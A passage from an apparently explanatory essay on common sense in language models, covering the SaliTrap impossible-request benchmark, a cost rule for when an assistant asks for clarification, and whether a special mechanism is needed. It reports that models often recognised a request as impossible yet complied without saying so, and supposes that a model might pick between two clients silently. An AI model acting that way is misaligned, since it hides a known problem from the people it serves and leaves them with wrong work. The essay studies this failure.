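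The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 54.8% of the requests, and eight models succeeded on fewer than 30%. Models were more likely to fail when a request contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues chose requests that a strong model had already failed, so these figures do not measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

The models often noticed the problem and went along with the request anyway. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did this on 44.0% of requests, more often than it passed (27.1%). The researchers took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the original task. Each model answered more than 90% of these questions correctly, which is good evidence that the models had the knowledge and failed to apply it. But the follow-up left out cases where a model had shown no sign of noticing the problem, and some of those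 failures may come from missing knowledge.

Wu and colleagues also tried telling two models to check first whether the task was possible, which raised their scores substantially. But such instructions may not work in every prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a set of reasoning instructions produced the right answer to the car wash question every time in a ten-line prompt, but at most 30% of the time inside a 60-line prompt from a commercial product.

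### When the right response is a question

Sometimes common sense cannot settle what a speaker means. Suppose the employee at the invoicing firm tells a model to resend Harper's invoice, but the firm has two clients called Harper. If the records don't show which one she means, a sensible assistant will ask.

It would be just as unhelpful to ask about everything. A sensible rule is to ask when:

chance of guessing wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

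Suppose a question takes the employee one minute to answer, and an invoice sent to the wrong client takes 20 minutes to fix. If the model is 90% sure which Harper she means, guessing wastes two minutes on average (0.1 × 20), so it should ask. If it is 99% sure, guessing wastes only 0.2 minutes on average, so it should go ahead.

To follow this rule, a model has to detect that there are two readings, estimate how likely each one is, and estimate how serious a mistake would be. The method for solving Winograd schemas already compares two readings, and a program could request help whenever their probabilities were close. But the probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, so it may be a poor measure of how confident the model should be.

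The usual tests cannot show whether a model would ask for clarification, because they offer only fixed answers. A Winograd schema has two, a SimpleBench question has six, and Opper's models had to choose between "walk" and "drive". Levesque's rules for Winograd schemas also exclude sentences that would make a reasonable person ask what the speaker meant. SaliTrap comes closer to testing this, because a model passes by objecting to the request. Its results suggest that a model can notice a problem without raising it. A model that goes along with a request it has recognised as impossible might also guess between two Harpers without mentioning the second.

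People do not always notice ambiguity either. Davis once read that a modern novelist had found letters from the Victorian writer George Meredith to "his" great-great-grandmother. Davis thought this meant Meredith's great-great-grandmother, and realised only later in the article that it meant the novelist's. To match people, a machine would have to ask for clarification about as sensibly as they do, but it could still make mistakes like this one.

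### A necessary ability without a special mechanism

The claim about common sense combines the idea that human-level cognition includes working out what people mean with the idea that a machine needs a special mechanism to do it.

By definition, human-level artificial cognition requires resolving ambiguous language, since a machine that kept choosing the wrong meaning could not translate a story, follow instructions or advise a customer as well as people do.

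The evidence is against the second. Sharma's program had a separate reasoning mechanism and failed when people stopped preparing its input. GPT-3 had no component dedicated to pronouns or everyday facts, yet it scored within a few points of people on the schemas. Language models follow Weaver's plan of looking at the surrounding words, but they also use weights trained on a vast amount of other text. Those weights supply some of the knowledge that Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia would have held, without anyone having to write the entries.

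The best remaining argument for a special mechanism is that the schemas were too easy and that SaliTrap shows what machines lack. McCarthy was concerned with whether a machine could work out for itself which knowledge a problem requires, and the models in Wu and colleagues' test did badly at this. But the models already had much of the knowledge, and a short instruction to check the request helped them use it. Further training might make such checks routine without a new component.

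The newest models in that test came out in April 2026, so the test gives little idea of how GPT-6 Astra or its successors would do. New trick questions written after a model's training ended would be a fairer test than the car wash question, which thousands of people have now discussed online. The case for a separate mechanism would be much stronger if models trained in the usual way stopped improving on such questions while people still found them easy.
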